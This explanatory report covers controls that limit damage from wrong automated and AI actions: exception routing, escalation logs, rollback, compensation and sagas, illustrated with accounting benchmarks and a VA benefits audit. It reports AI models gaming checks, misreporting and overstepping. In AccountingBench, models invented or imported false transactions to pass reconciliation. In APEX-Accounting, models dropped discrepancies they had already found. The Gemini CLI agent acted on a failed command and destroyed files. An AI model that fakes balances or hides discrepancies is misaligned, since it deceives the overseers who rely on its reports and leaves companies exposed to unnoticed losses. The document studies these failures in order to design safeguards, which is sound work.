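# Rollback, Escalation Logging and Exception Routing as Controls for Wrong Outputs from Automated and AI Systems

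## How a wrong automated action causes damage, and the three controls

Exception routing, escalation logging and rollback limit the damage when an automated system does something wrong. Exception routing holds back doubtful cases before the system acts on them. Escalation logging brings a problem to someone who can stop the system. Rollback and similar methods reverse what the system has already done. All three controls are older than the AI models that now approve invoices and edit databases, and much of what engineers know about them comes from ordinary software.

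An invented example shows where each control acts. A company uses software to pay its suppliers. One supplier emails a bill for £1,000, hears nothing, and sends it again a week later, changing the reference from 1047 to 1047-A. The software treats the second copy as a new bill and pays both.

Both payments went out by straight-through processing, meaning that the software completed each case without human involvement. Yet the company's own records showed a mismatch, a disagreement between two records that should agree, because it had ordered goods for £1,000 and now had bills for £2,000. Companies let software accept small mismatches, such as a few pence of rounding, up to a limit called the tolerance. A case with a larger mismatch becomes an exception, which the system passes to a person or a stricter process instead of completing it by itself. Exception routing is the set of rules that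 determine which cases become exceptions and who receives them. If those rules had compared the total billed with the total ordered, a clerk would have seen the second bill before the company paid it.

A system can block exact repeats of an action without human review by using idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a unique label on an action. The system records the labels it has already acted on and ignores any new request that carries one of them. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), an audit of the US government's central payment agency, describes a system without this protection. Some federal agencies submit international payments in batches called schedules. A batch is a group of actions that a system carries out together under one identifier. The payment system did not stop these agencies from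 using a schedule number twice, and it issued duplicate payments. The auditors recommended a control to block repeated numbers within a fiscal year. Managers agreed to add one, but they held the agency that certifies a payment responsible for any error in it.

Such a label only works if both requests are checked against the same list. The Irish Times' *HSE paid €720,000 invoice twice using different systems, audit finds* (2025) reports that two areas of Ireland's health service paid the same €723,000 invoice in December 2021 using separate financial systems. The health service had not recovered the money when it published its accounts for 2024. The American and Irish cases concern conventional payment systems, but an AI model that approves invoices would need the same protection.

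Suppose a clerk notices that the second £1,000 has gone out but may not have the power to stop payments. Escalation means passing a problem to someone with the authority to stop or change the system, and it relies on two records. The action log records what the system did, when, on what input and under which version of its rules or model. A finance manager can use it to find out whether the software has double-paid one supplier or four hundred. The escalation log records who raised a problem, who received it, what they decided and by when. Without it, the clerk's report can sit in an inbox while the software keeps making payments.

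Gaps in the action log are costly too. *Shire audit exposes $242K double payment blunder and other failures* (Predovnik, 2026) reports that an Australian council paid the same suppliers twice in July 2025. The duplicate payment came to A$242,521, and the council's accounting system had no record of it, so a search of the accounts alone would have missed it.

Finally, the company repairs the error by asking the supplier to return the £1,000. The refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets one already completed. Rollback, which restores stored data or software to an earlier recorded state, would not have recovered the money. If the software has paid four hundred suppliers twice, the company will want a one-step reversal, a single command that rolls back or compensates for every action in a batch.

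### Undoing, restoring and compensating

A database groups related changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. The changes become permanent at the commit. Until then, the ROLLBACK command in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, discards every update made in the current transaction. If the payment software has marked the bill as paid and lowered the cash balance, and a check then fails before the commit, the database can discard both changes. Outside a transaction, ROLLBACK only produces a warning.

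After the commit, an administrator can restore a stored copy using the procedure in PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*. The database writes every change to a log. The administrator loads a backup and replays the log from that point to a chosen moment, restoring the data as they stood then. But this method can only restore the whole database cluster, so going back to 9:00 to remove a wrong entry made at 9:05 also removes every correct entry made after 9:00. Nor does it return the money the bank has already sent. The restored records would even show the bill as unpaid, so the software might pay it a third time.

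Compensation is therefore the only remedy left for completed actions in the outside world. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, separated "protected" actions, which a system can undo, from "real" ones, which it cannot, such as a cash machine handing over notes. Once a transaction commits, only a further transaction can alter its effects, so an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment. Gray traced the practice to bookkeeping, where accountants annotate an error and add a compensating entry rather than ever altering the books, so the history stays complete. The software-design reference site Enterprise Integration Patterns gives the similar example of a reversed bank transfer. The account balance returns to its earlier value, but the record now contains both the mistaken transfer and the one that offset it.

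Choosing the right offset requires knowledge of the business. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods. The sale may already have triggered an order for new stock and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to cancel the order, whether to keep the name, and whether to give a refund or store credit. No database can derive those answers from the old values. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software developers, warns that restoring the old values may also overwrite changes that other programs have made in the meantime.

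Compensation may also require help from outsiders who have no obligation to the company. On Christmas Day 2021, the bank Santander sent out 75,000 duplicate payments worth £130 million to people and firms that worked for or with 2,000 of its business customers in Britain. Harty (2021), in *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*, reported that the bank had fixed the scheduling issue that caused the error but had to work through the recipients' banks to recover the money.

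### Sagas

Paying a bill takes several steps, often in several systems, and some steps finish long before the last one starts. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, addressed a version of this problem in databases, where a long transaction ties up resources that shorter ones are waiting for. They proposed dividing the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run between the steps. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the part already done.

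If the payment is run as a saga, the software might record the bill, reserve money in a department's budget, send the payment and email the supplier a confirmation. The compensating actions are to cancel the record, release the reservation, request a refund and send a correction. If the budget has no money left, the software cancels the record and stops. A later failure is harder to repair. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with sagas built into one of its products, gives the example of a transfer that debits an account at one bank and then fails to credit an account at another. The debit is already final at the first bank, so the software coordinating the transfer cannot simply undo it.

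The order of the steps therefore matters. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the pivot and recommends putting irreversible steps after all the critical checks. In the example, the search for duplicate bills should come before the payment.

Compensation can also fail. Korth and his co-authors required that a compensating transaction, once begun, must complete. Microsoft's guide accepts that it may not, and tells developers to record the compensation's progress, make every step safe to repeat, and alert a person when repeated attempts fail. A refund request needs its own idempotency key, or a retry might produce a second refund. Gray had already suggested a last resort in 1981, a compensating transaction that just sends a human the message "Help, I can't handle this", which in present terms makes the failed repair an exception.

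A saga that reacts only to failed steps would not have reversed the double payment, because every step succeeded. Korth and his co-authors called such a transaction "committed erroneously". Nothing in the system indicated a problem, and the reason to undo the transaction came later, from outside. Someone has to notice the error and order the reversal. The software can carry it out only if it still has the instructions for undoing each step after the process has finished.

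### Putting a number on the damage

A rough formula shows what each control is worth:

D = n × p × T × [r × k + (1 − r) × c]

D is the total damage. The system carries out n actions per hour, a share p of them are wrong, and T is the number of hours until someone stops the system, so n × p × T is the number of wrong actions. The bracket is the average cost of one wrong action, where r is the share of wrong actions that the company can reverse, k is the cost of reversing one, and c is the loss from one that is not reversed.

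A hypothetical system takes 600 actions an hour, and 1% of them are wrong. Each reversal costs £5, and each unreversed error costs £200.

| Case | Wrong actions | Average cost of each | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after 24 hours, 90% reversible | 144 | £24.50 | £3,528 |
| Stopped after 24 hours, nothing reversible | 144 | £200 | £28,800 |
| Stopped after 1 hour, 90% reversible | 6 | £24.50 | £147 |

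Escalation shortens T. Reversal tools raise r, and a one-step reversal also lowers k, since staff no longer handle each refund separately. Exception routing lowers p, but the saving depends heavily on which errors it catches. In the 24-hour case with 90% reversible, the fourteen or so irreversible errors account for £2,880 of the £3,528. Catching seven of those saves £1,400, compared with about £170 for seven errors caught at random. A company with few clerks should therefore send them the payments it could not get back, and weigh the cost of their time against the loss they prevent.

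The formula has other gaps. It measures every harm in pounds, but money cannot repair some harms, such as a family losing its home after a benefit is wrongly stopped. It also counts each error once, so it underestimates the damage when other programs act on a wrong record, as with the stock order in the returned goods example. In such cases the damage grows faster than T. Finally, the formula treats r as fixed, although r can change if a supplier spends the money or goes out of business before the company asks for it.

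### Faulty rules and model errors

The formula also works only if the company can tell which actions were wrong. How hard that is depends on what made the mistake.

A faulty rule repeats the same error in every matching case. If the payment software compares bill numbers character by character, it will miss every duplicate with an added letter. The complaints look alike, which helps staff spot the cause. Once an engineer has found it, the company can list the affected payments with one search of the action log and reverse them together. Restoring the previous version of the rule prevents further errors of that kind, provided that version was sound.

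An AI model can err on one bill and get a nearly identical one right. It might recognise 1047-A as a copy, then pay another bill twice because the second scan had a different layout, and give a sensible-looking explanation for doing so. In *Remediation*, a 2025 blog post on recovery after AI errors, Vanlightly points out that a model's results can have the correct structure and pass validation checks while their content is badly wrong. The post argues from two incidents and gives no error rates. A check for missing fields or impossible amounts will not catch a plausible mistake, and scattered mistakes produce no cluster of similar complaints, so T gets longer.

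Reversal loses more of its value when errors are scattered. In the 24-hour example, the software made 14,400 payments, 144 of them wrong. If a faulty rule caused the errors, a search can find all 144. If a model made scattered errors, no search can pick them out, and reversing the whole batch would undo 14,256 correct payments. Checking every payment by hand at, say, 50p each would cost £7,200, about twice the damage in the table. Checking a random sample would be cheaper but would only show roughly how many payments were wrong, not which ones. The difference between rules and models is one of degree, since a model can also misread every bill that uses one supplier's template, and those errors are as easy to search for as a rule's. Where errors are scattered, checks before payment are worth more because repair afterwards is so expensive.

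Leaving the repair to the model that made the mistake is also risky. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked, and the moves destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked the agent to undo the moves, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Researchers have since built software that undoes agents' actions from outside the model, but any such tool needs a log of what the computer did rather than what the model reported.

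## Invoice matching and AI bookkeeping

The standard method of exception routing in accounts departments is the three-way match, in which a company compares three documents before it pays for goods. The purchase order records what the company ordered and at what price, the goods receipt records what arrived, and the invoice is the supplier's bill. Conventional rule-based software makes the comparison. An AI model that approves invoices either feeds information into this comparison or replaces it.

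Invoice matching depends on different people writing the documents. A buyer writes the order, a warehouse worker counts the delivery and the supplier issues the invoice. If one of them makes a mistake or cheats, that person's document will usually not match the other two.

In Oracle Payables, a widely used accounting program, the match has four steps:

1. A clerk or a scanning program enters the invoice and links each line to a line of the purchase order.
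2. The program compares the quantity and price on the invoice with those on the order. A company that stops here has a two-way match.
3. The program compares the quantity on the invoice with the quantity on the goods receipt.
4. If a mismatch exceeds its tolerance, the program places a hold on the invoice, which blocks payment until the hold is gone.

The company sets a tolerance for each comparison, usually as a percentage, and can add absolute limits. The checks flag only overcharging, so an invoice for fewer units than arrived will pass.

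Suppose a company orders 100 units at £10 each and 96 arrive. The supplier invoices 100 units at £10.30 each, a total of £1,030. The company owes £960, the agreed price of the 96 units it received. Of the £70 difference, £41.20 is for the four missing units and £28.80 is the extra 30p on each of the others. The company's tolerance is 2% on quantity and 5% on price.

| Comparison | Invoice | Other document | Excess | Tolerance | Result |
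|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity against order | 100 | 100 | 0% | 2% | Pass |
| Quantity against receipt | 100 | 96 | 4.2% | 2% | Hold |
| Price against order | £10.30 | £10.00 | 3% | 5% | Pass |

Oracle calls this hold "Qty Rec", short for quantity received. If the four missing units turn up and the warehouse records them, the program finds no mismatch the next time it validates the invoice and lifts the hold. Otherwise, a user with the right to release holds can lift it manually. Some other kinds of hold stay in place until someone corrects the underlying error. The company chooses who can release holds. It makes sense to send a quantity hold to someone in purchasing or the warehouse, who can find out what arrived, and not let the clerk who entered the invoice release it.

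Releasing the hold does not correct the bill. If a manager lifts it by hand without asking for a credit, the company pays the full £1,030. If a clerk first cuts the quantity to 96, the company still pays £988.80, which includes an extra £28.80 from the higher price. The system raises no exception for that amount because the price was within tolerance.

Setting a tolerance means accepting errors up to a certain size, which can be hard to see when the tolerance is a percentage. At 5%, a company could overpay a £200,000 order by £10,000 before the price check placed a hold, so absolute limits are useful. A supplier who learns the tolerance can also overcharge by slightly less than it every time.

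Nor can the match help with bills that have no order or delivery behind them, such as rent, and those need some other check.

### Deciding which cases a person should see

A tolerance measures the size of a mismatch and ignores how likely it is that something is wrong. A better routing rule uses both. Let p be the chance that an invoice contains an error, L the loss if the company pays it anyway, and h the cost of having a person review it. Paying without review costs p × L on average. If the reviewer catches every error, review costs h. The company should therefore send the invoice to a person when

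p × L > h, or equivalently p > h / L.

With a loss of £400 and a review cost of £6, the threshold is 1.5%. At that error rate, a clerk would review about 67 invoices to find one error. The reviews would cost about £400, the same as the loss they prevented.

The idea comes from pattern recognition, where engineers call it the reject option. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) considers a classifier that can decline to answer. The best rule is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a fixed threshold, determined by the costs of errors and of declining. If correct answers cost nothing, this rule reduces to the one above, with the cost of human review as the cost of declining.

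L is the bracketed term in the earlier damage formula, so it depends on how easily the company can reverse a payment already sent. If a review costs £6, the averages calculated there give a threshold of 24% when the company can reverse 90% of its errors (L = £24.50) and 3% when it can reverse none (L = £200).

L also varies from one invoice to the next. The £70 overcharge above is worth reviewing only if the chance of error is above 8.6%, but for a bill that could lose the company £12,000, the threshold is 0.05%. A single cut-off, such as sending a clerk every invoice on which the AI model's confidence is below 98.5%, is therefore right only for invoices where an error would cost about £400.

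The model's confidence may also not match the real error rate. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the invoices to which it assigns a 1% chance of error turn out to be wrong. Suppose 4% of them are actually wrong. Under the rule, the company still pays these invoices without review, because 1% is below the threshold. It loses £16 per invoice on average, when a £6 review would have prevented the loss. Reviewers can't detect the problem because they never see these invoices. Automated approvals of benefit claims have the same problem.

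To find out, the company has to check a random sample of the payments that no one reviewed. If staff examine 200 of them and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate in that group is below 1.5%. At £6 each, the sample costs £1,200. They would need to repeat the check when the model changes, and probably when the mix of suppliers changes.

The rule also assumes a perfect reviewer with unlimited time. If reviewers catch only a share d of the errors they see, the threshold rises to h / (d × L). With d at 60%, it rises from 1.5% to 2.5%. Less accurate reviewers should receive fewer cases because each £6 review prevents less loss. More errors get through whether or not the threshold is raised.

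Clerks' time is often the tighter limit. If the rule picks out 120 invoices a day and the clerks can review only 80 properly, they should start with those with the highest p × L, assuming all reviews take about the same time. A 3% chance of losing £2,000 has an expected loss of £60, so it comes before a 20% chance of losing £50, which has an expected loss of £10. If the eightieth invoice has an expected loss of £15, the threshold is in practice £15, and the company can use the expected losses on the remaining 40 to estimate what another clerk would be worth. If the clerks instead rush through all 120, d falls, but the company's records will still show that a person approved every invoice.

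### Books that balance and are wrong

Some AI models now keep the books as well as reading invoices, and a July 2025 test showed how this can defeat a check. Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, built the test, AccountingBench, from one year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books each month by recording the month's transactions and confirming that the balances agreed with outside records such as bank statements. A certified accountant's figures served as the standard.

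According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but later were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before working out what the source data meant. They then failed to correct these mistakes, which made the following months harder. Poor arithmetic can't fully explain the errors, because the models could write and run their own Python programs.

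The models had nonetheless been passing the monthly reconciliation checks. Penrose explained that there were ways to cheat, by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up", according to a Hacker News thread reproduced by frontpage. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. A few models gave up instead. One commenter preferred those for accounting work, which is reasonable because an unfinished month goes back to a person as an exception.

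An automated bookkeeping system can hide a mismatch by inventing an entry. Suppose a company's books show £50,000 in the bank and the bank statement shows £49,300. The missing £700 might be a fee, a theft or a payment that someone entered twice. A careful bookkeeper looks for the cause and reports the mismatch if they can't find one. But a system that can write to the books can also add a £700 entry for miscellaneous expenses. The balances then agree, so the check passes and no one investigates. The check misses the invented entry because the system controls one of the two numbers being compared.

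Human bookkeepers also hide discrepancies, as several of the Hacker News commenters pointed out, and they do it often enough that accountants have a name for it, a plug entry. But a company can question or dismiss a bookkeeper who does this, and that prospect deters some people.

The three-way match is harder to satisfy in this way because the payment software doesn't write the goods receipt. The match would lose that advantage if the company let an AI agent record deliveries. In the earlier example, the agent could clear the hold by recording four more units. A system should therefore not be able to change the records that the company checks it against. Any entry without an outside document to support it should also become an exception, even if the totals agree. Penrose's experience suggests that an instruction in the prompt is a poor substitute for either measure.

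*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder version of the same effect in an experiment that gave models bundles of documents from fictional businesses, including invoices, bank statements and contracts. Each model had to write the accounting entries, cite the documents that supported them and produce a balance sheet. Some bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose parts did not add up to its total. For those bundles, the correct response was to report the contradiction and not produce a balance sheet.

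In one version of the test, a program calculated the balance sheet implied by the model's own entries, compared it with the one the model reported, and sent back any differences. The model then had one chance to revise its answer. For three models, the share of fully correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the share of contradictions correctly reported fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash. Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushed the models to reconcile documents when they should have reported the contradictions.

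Only 23 bundles in this part of the test had contradictions, so the falls correspond to about twelve, four and three bundles, and the smallest could be chance. But a second round of feedback increased Gemini's loss to 22 points, which is too large to be chance. The models had not been told to make the figures agree at any cost, but a list of differences was enough to shift some of their answers that way. A company that gives its bookkeeping model this sort of feedback should therefore run a separate check for contradictions first.

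### How accurate the models are now

AccountingBench tested the models of mid-2025, and scores on other tests have risen since. The most frequently updated of these tests is from DualEntry, a company that sells accounting software. It has 101 tasks in eight categories, including bank reconciliation, month-end close and accounts payable (suppliers' bills). In an early run, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 66.0% (DualEntry, *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*). By March 2026, GPT-5.4 ranked first among 19 models with 77.3% (Bacudo, 2026, *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high*). In the August update, Grok 4.5 ranked first among 42 models with 84.2% (DualEntry, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*). A later version of DualEntry's leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 82.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 81.2%.

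The test has 101 tasks, so each is worth about one percentage point. The rise from 66% to 84% is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 is two tasks. Only 13 tasks concern suppliers' bills and payments. DualEntry also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *AI Accounting Benchmark* (2026) calls the test independent, but in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, the company's co-founder concludes that AI needs "system-level controls and validation", the kind of product accounting software companies sell.

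Accuracy also varies by task, which the average doesn't show. ERP News reported accuracy above 90% for classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but much lower scores on the month-end close. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* claims that the best models outperformed outsourced accountants at classifying 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Digits also sells accounting software, and its own product came first.

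The models do worse on longer tasks. Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models, and Ramp, which sells finance software, built APEX-Accounting, a benchmark based on the month-end close. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote the tasks, each set in a fictional company with its own records and software. Mercor has published top scores of 56.4% on a set of 160 tasks and 71.5% on a set of 100, which are hard to compare because the task sets differ.

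Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes how a model may identify a discrepancy early on, then leave it out of the final journal entry or contradict it. An accountant who saw only that entry would have no reason to look further. A company could guard against this by having the software save each discrepancy as an exception as soon as the model reports it, so that nothing the model writes later can remove it.

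FinBalance shows in the most detail where the errors arise, although its documents are synthetic and cleaner than real ones. GPT-5 did best of the six models tested, producing fully correct balance sheets for 46% of the ordinary document bundles. Accuracy fell sharply on harder bundles. Gemini 3 Flash was right on about 90% of the simplest bundles, which had around ten documents each, and on almost none of the hardest, which had around thirty.

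Many of the individual entries were plausible even when the balance sheet was wrong. DeepSeek Chat reported a correct balance sheet for 7% of bundles, but when a program added up the model's entries, the result was correct for 47%. Companies can close that gap cheaply by using ordinary software for the addition.

The citations are a harder problem. In a smaller run with Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Firmer instructions about citing evidence made almost no difference. A reviewer who follows a wrong citation may reject a correct entry or approve it without checking anything relevant.

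The contradictions are the closest thing in FinBalance to an invoice exception. The six models made 1,380 attempts in total on bundles containing a contradiction. They detected that something was wrong in 1,110 of them (80%), and also identified the right type in 72%. The success rate was 98% for bank statements with a wrong closing balance, 68% for two documents using the same reference number for incompatible transactions, and 60% for invoices whose figures did not add up to the stated total. A few lines of code can add up an invoice and look for a repeated reference number, so there is little reason to leave either job to a language model.

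None of these scores is enough to set the right level of human review, because two models with the same accuracy could need very different amounts. A model with 84% accuracy is wrong 16% of the time, more than ten times the 1.5% threshold. If the company couldn't tell the good answers from the bad, it would have to review everything of similar value. But if the model were well calibrated, most of its answers might have a tiny chance of error, and the clerks could concentrate on the rest. The real error rate may also be lower, since benchmark tasks are probably harder than an average invoice.

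Some evidence suggests that pairing a model with an accountant works well in practice. Public Accountant cites a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants using AI tools finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality. They moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to quality checks and talking to clients.

### A language model as the reviewer

If clerks are the bottleneck, a company might use a second AI model as the reviewer. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called FinED-Bench. The researchers used GPT-4o to plant errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, and five finance experts checked the errors. The documents contain 4,123 errors. Some are visible to anyone, such as a date of 31 April. Finding others requires financial knowledge or comparing distant parts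 of the document, as when a tax rate is 6% on one page and 8% on another.

GPT-4o had the best overall score of the models tested on the full set. Two second-year finance students provided a human comparison on 100 of the documents.

| Type of error | Errors GPT-4o found | GPT-4o's flags that were correct | Errors the students found | Students' flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
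| Financial knowledge | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

On F1, the combined measure that He and colleagues use, the students scored 64% and GPT-4o 48%. F1 gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms, which have very different consequences for a company deciding what to review. GPT-4o found more of the errors than the students did in every category, but on the benchmark's averages it also raised nearly five incorrect flags per document, along with about three correct ones. At that rate, almost every document would go to a person, and the routing would save no work.

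The scoring is a little harsh for this purpose. A flag counted as correct only if the model also named the right type of error, so some of the "incorrect" flags pointed to real mistakes that a clerk would still have found. However, GPT-4o planted the errors and helped vet them, which may have made them easier for that model to find.

The results were worst on the errors that matter most in invoices. GPT-4o found 22% of the calculation errors. It found 60% of the numbers that disagreed between parts of a document, but fewer than one in ten of its flags for such disagreements were correct. As with FinBalance, ordinary code is better suited to these checks.

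Newer models do better, at least on false alarms. On a small English set of 56 documents, 57% of GPT-5's flags were correct, and it found half of the errors. No humans were tested on that set, and GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may well do better. The human baseline is also low because it comes from two students rather than experienced accountants. Accountants make mistakes too, though. In a 2024 survey by the research firm Gartner, cited by He et al., a third of finance staff reported making several errors a week.

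An automated reviewer that misses half the errors can't replace a clerk, but it can help decide which invoices a clerk checks. Suppose 1% of a company's 10,000 invoices are wrong, each error costs £400 and each human review costs £6. Reviewing every invoice would cost £60,000 to prevent £40,000 of losses, so without more information the company should review none. A review is worth its cost only when the chance of an error is above 1.5% (£6 divided by £400). Now suppose a model flags half of the wrong invoices and 10% of the correct ones, giving 1,040 flagged invoices, of which 50 are wrong. The error rate is 4.8% among the flagged invoices and 0.6% among the others, so only the flagged ones are worth reviewing. If the clerks catch every error in them, the company spends £6,240 and prevents £20,000 of losses.

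The false alarm rate here is an assumption, and a company would have to measure its own. The calculation also depends on the second model finding the first one's errors. If the same model enters the invoices and then checks them, it may well misread a figure the same way twice. The share of errors found would then be lower than in a test with planted mistakes.

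## Automated survivor benefits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

Exception routing can also send the wrong cases to human reviewers. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses software to decide some claims from the families of deceased veterans, and its staff decide only those the software cannot grant. When the software grants a claim, the department can pay it before anyone has reviewed it.

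The benefit is Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly tax-free payment to the surviving spouse, children or parents of a veteran whose death was service-connected (resulting from an injury or illness linked to military service). The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which pays the department's benefits, began phasing in the software in May 2020. The department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), examined the software in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims*, published on 30 April 2026.

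The software follows fixed rules and is not an AI model. It handles a claim in four steps:

1. It scans documents such as the application and the death certificate, and extracts data from them.
2. It applies rules that VBA's pension staff wrote and the department's programmers turned into code.
3. If the claim meets every rule, it writes the decision, authorises the payment and produces a letter to the survivor.
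4. If the claim fails a rule at any stage, it passes the claim to staff, who gather evidence and decide it by hand.

This arrangement protects families from being refused by a machine, which is a sensible priority, but it does much less to prevent wrong approvals. If the software misreads a document and concludes that the claim fails a rule, the claim goes to a person who can correct the mistake. But if the misreading makes the claim appear to meet every rule, the software grants it instead of routing it as an exception to someone who might notice the error. In terms of the threshold rule for invoices, VBA was treating the chance of error in the claims it granted automatically as zero.

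Automated software sends a denial to staff only if its rules require it. In *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed*, an earlier review of VBA's pension automation, VA OIG estimated that the software had mishandled 9,800 claims for the cost of transporting a veteran's remains. The software denied many claims that it should have passed to a claims processor, because it had no rules for handling this benefit properly. Survivors received about $1.9 million less than they should have. VA OIG closed both recommendations in 2025, after VBA aligned its policy and software.

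### What the review found

VA OIG sampled 160 survivor claims that the software had granted between September 2023 and August 2024. In half of them, hypertension (high blood pressure) had caused or contributed to the death. VA OIG used the sample to estimate how many of about 8,100 automated grants had each problem.

| Problem | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all grants |
|---|---|---|
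| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation then required | 159 | At least 7,900 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Internal summary sheet was in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |
| Payment was wrong | 9 | At least 190 |

The headline of Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) overstates this finding. VA OIG found that the available evidence supported most of the grants. The problem that affected nearly all the claims was in the paperwork. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and often left out the documents that showed the claimant was the surviving spouse.

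The estimate of wrong payments, on the other hand, is probably too low. VA OIG reported that at least 2% of the grants led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. Those figures are the lower limits of its estimates, and the central estimates are 418 grants, or about 5%, and $6.7 million. The team preferred the lower limits because nine cases are too few for a precise figure, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 124 to 713 grants. Public Radio East also described the $2.7 million as overpayments, but the total includes underpayments, such as when the software failed to add the extra amount for a surviving spouse who needed a caregiver.

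The review did not sample decisions made by staff, so it can't show whether the software does better or worse than they do. Pension staff told the team that claims processors in the field often left out the long explanation too. VA OIG briefed VBA on its preliminary findings in March 2025, but still found similar errors when it checked 20 automated decisions from September and October of that year.

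Some of the paperwork errors can harm survivors later. A favourable finding is a decision on a point of fact, such as that the veteran had qualifying service, and it binds the department in later reviews unless there was a clear and unmistakable error. A widow whose letter doesn't mention the finding may not know she can rely on it. The list of evidence also serves as a partial action log, because without it neither the survivor nor a later reviewer can tell from the decision which documents the software used.

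A VBA analyst had reported the missing evidence in April 2020 through the department's system for tracking software defects, but the report was closed the same month. VA OIG concluded that the pension service, which had written the rules the analyst was questioning, took no action because it believed that naming the application in the letter and the death certificate in the decision would satisfy the law. As an escalation log, the tracking system recorded enough for investigators to work out years later what had happened. Such a log is more useful if someone outside the team responsible for the fault also has to agree to close a report.

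### A claim approved by mistake

*VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits* (Lostritto, 2026) describes one wrong payment in which the claim passed every rule but did not qualify. The veteran died in 2023 of acute respiratory failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and congestive heart failure and pulmonary hypertension contributed to the death. None of these conditions was service-connected. The veteran did have service-connected hypertension, but this is a different illness from pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs rather than in those that supply the rest of the body.

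The software treated two conditions as the same one and granted the claim. According to Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims*, the decision took two days and the payments came to $22,692. A person handling the claim would have needed a medical opinion connecting the two conditions, and there was none.

The published accounts don't explain how the rule compared the conditions, but it probably accepted a match on the word "hypertension". The invented payment software had the opposite fault, missing the duplicate bill 1047-A because its comparison was too strict. A stricter comparison would have been safer for the survivor's claim, because it would have found no match and sent the claim to staff. But staff would also have had to review more claims where the death certificate used a different name for the same illness.

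An AI model reading the certificate might well have told the two conditions apart. But if VBA replaced the rules with a model and kept the same routing, the model's wrong approvals would also go out without anyone seeing them.

As with unreviewed invoices, VBA could detect such errors by checking a random sample of the grants. If 5% of grants lead to a wrong payment, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If 2% do, the same chance requires a sample of about 150. VBA did review the quality of automated decisions during this period, so the main weakness was what the reviewers looked for.

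### Unequal quality checks

VBA's pension service used one checklist for decisions made by staff and another for decisions made by the software. The manual checklist covers whether the decision fully summarizes the evidence, whether staff researched the claim properly, and whether the overall decision is appropriate. The automated checklist focuses on whether the software extracted the data correctly, followed its rules, and reached the intended result.

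Checking a decision against the rules can't reveal that a rule is wrong. In the pulmonary hypertension claim, the software may have read the death certificate correctly and followed its instructions exactly. The automated checklist covered whether the grant was correct, so a careful reviewer could still have caught the error. But it did not require a thorough evaluation of the evidence cited in the decision, where the reviewer would have found the problem. It also omitted the favourable findings and the dates on which evidence arrived, so a letter could pass without either.

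In its reply to the review, VBA defended the difference by arguing that manual checklists exist to identify "human variance", which fixed rules do not have. This is a fair reason to check fewer automated decisions, because software that follows fixed rules will treat identical claims identically, but it doesn't justify checking each one less thoroughly. All 160 decisions in the sample failed to list the evidence properly, so a reviewer who applied the manual checklist to any one of them should have found the fault. The argument for checking fewer decisions is weaker for an AI model, because its errors can be scattered.

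Quality checks would still be needed if people were more involved. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands of Decisions* (2025) concerns an employee whose job was to review each claim file before releasing the money.

### The recommendations and VBA's replies

The third of VA OIG's three recommendations concerns the PACT Act, a 2022 law that required the department to send Congress a plan for modernising its benefits software. The plan had to describe how the department would incorporate certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that staff should continue to approve claims. The department did not disclose in the plan that the software was already granting some survivors' claims with no human involvement.

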